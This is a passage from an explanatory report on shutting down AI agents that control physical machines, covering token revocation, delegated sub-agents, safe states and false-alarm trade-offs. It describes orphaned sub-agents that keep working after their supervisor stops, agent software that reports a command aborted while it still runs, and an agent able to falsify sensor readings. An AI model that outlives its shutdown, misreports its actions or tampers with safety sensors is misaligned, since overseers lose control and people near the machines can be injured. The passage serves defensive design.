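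The server can also send a signal to every enforcement point as soon as it revokes a token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, recommends the foundation's Shared Signals Framework for sending these signals in nearly real time. Parakhin points out that if the server waits for every recipient to confirm, a single offline agent can hang the process. The owner can combine signals with a regular check of the list, so that a gateway that misses a signal still receives the update within 30 seconds.

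Another method is to limit how many commands a token permits. The table compares these methods for a token that the owner revokes just after the server issues it.

| Method | Further commands at one every two seconds | At 100 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 10 minutes | 300 | 60,000 |
| List fetched every 30 seconds | 15 | 3,000 |
| Signal that arrives after 2 seconds | 1 | 200 |
| Token valid for 20 commands | 20 | 20 |

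Only the last method gives the same result for a fast agent as for a slow one. But ten sub-agents allowed 20 commands each could still send 200 in total, and a single command to start a conveyor can injure somebody. The number of commands is a poor measure of harm for a conveyor, though a better one for a drone that needs many small corrections to travel far.

Delegation makes revocation harder. If the orchestrator has derived narrower tokens for its sub-agents without contacting the server, revoking the orchestrator's token may not affect those tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls this problem "largely unsolved". A gateway can help by checking every token in the chain against the revocation list and refusing any sub-agent whose parent token is on it.

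Some designs avoid revocation altogether. Prakash's protocol relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent sending one command every two seconds could send almost 1,800 before its token expired. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens as one option, but describes the delay of checking with a server as acceptable in most cases.

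### Agents that keep running

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), testers interrupted an agent's software while it was running a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials.

Work that the agent has handed to other programs can continue for much longer. Suppose the orchestrator schedules a belt to start at 2 p.m. and tells a sub-agent to keep photographing shelves until further notice. At 1 p.m. the owner cancels the task, revokes the orchestrator's token and shuts down the computer it runs on. The scheduler has already accepted the 2 p.m. job and may run it with its own credentials. The sub-agent has become an orphan, a program that keeps working after its supervisor has stopped.

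Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that revocation has succeeded can all be misleading. A confirmed cancellation may mean only that a server accepted the request. Jobs on other computers may still be running after a program ends, and revoking a token doesn't cancel commands that a machine has already accepted. Stopping every related agent would also be a mistake, because a sub-agent may also be working for another manager whose permission is still valid.

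Their remedy is to retire the original grant and make every enforcement point refuse new commands that depend on it. The system then accounts for each queued job and message. If any part can't provide evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the grant without blocking commands at the receiving end. It didn't take effect in either run that retired the grant and blocked those commands. The test was small and used their own software, and their guarantee explicitly doesn't cover whether anything in the physical world has stopped.

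*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping records of everything an agent starts, so that a shutdown controller can cancel the tasks, turn off schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to alter those records, and a separate verifier checks for anything still running. The controls that Reid and colleagues list for orphaned agents include shutting down all descendants, limiting agents' lifespans and capping the number of agents.

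The owner can also make a sub-agent's authority depend on regular proof that its orchestrator is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which limits how long sub-agents keep their authority after the orchestrator stops. If the limit is 30 seconds, four sub-agents that each send a command every two seconds can still send up to 60 commands. The design works well when the orchestrator crashes or the owner shuts it down, but it doesn't help while an intruder keeps the orchestrator running, because the proofs continue to arrive.

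### Machines that need a safe state

Even a shutdown that stops every agent can leave a machine in a dangerous state. When the commands stop, the machine needs a state it can stay in without harming anyone, and a way to reach that state without the agent.

| Machine | Danger if commands or power simply stop | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | Usually little, though parcels may pile up | Cut power to the motor |
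| Drone that can hover | It may drift or fall | Hover, then land in a clear place |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | It stalls if it loses too much speed | Circle in a safe area, then land |
| Heat-producing chemical reactor | Heat and pressure may build up | Stop adding reactants and keep cooling |

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish vehicles that can stop from those that must keep moving. Ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can safely repeat, such as a circle. It can follow that path only until it runs out of fuel.

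Shutting down a chemical process safely may take several actions in the right order. For example, an operator who cuts all power to a reactor also stops its cooling pump, while the chemicals inside continue to react. The controller therefore needs its own shutdown program and a source of power to complete it. Someone also has to test the program, since a plant may go years without using it.

The safe state can depend on the circumstances. Landing is sensible for drone 3 in an empty aisle but not above a worker. The drone should therefore already have a list of clear landing places, and enough reserve battery to reach one, before the owner revokes the sub-agent's authority.

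### The cost to availability

All of these protections will sometimes stop a machine that was working properly. The gateway that fetches a revocation list has to do something when it can't reach the server. If it blocks all start commands after one missed check, a two-minute network fault also stops new parcel runs. If it tolerates five minutes without a check, an intruder who can cut the connection to the server gets

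0.5 × 300 = 150 more commands

The warehouse can reasonably block start commands to its belt after one or two missed checks, or when the gateway itself breaks down. The gateway should keep accepting stop commands during the fault. Operators of a cooling pump would again need its local panel and automatic program before they could safely block remote commands.

Run-time assurance reduces performance. If a designer isn't sure how well a drone brakes and assumes it slows at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2, a drone 3 metres from a shelf is limited to about 2.3 metres per second instead of 3.1. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce this kind of caution by calculating the safe region more precisely. They also note that another form of run-time assurance, which adjusts commands continuously, can cause chattering, or rapid changes in the control signal. Designers commonly prevent rapid switching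 between two controllers by keeping the simple one in control until the machine is well inside the safe region, but this makes the interruption longer.

False alarms are another problem, especially if they lead staff to disable the protection. Suppose a plant has a sensor that wrongly triggers a shutdown in 1% of shifts and misses 1% of real dangers. With three independent sensors of the same quality, the owner can choose how many must detect danger before the plant shuts down.

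| Rule for shutting down | False shutdowns | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% of shifts | 1% |
| Any one of three | About 3% of shifts | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three | About 0.03% of shifts | About 0.03% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree improves on a single sensor in both respects, but it takes two more sensors. The figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Three identical sensors in the same dusty corner may all fail at once, and an agent that can alter one sensor's readings may be able to alter them all. Using different kinds of sensor, with at least one wired directly to the shutdown, makes both problems less likely.
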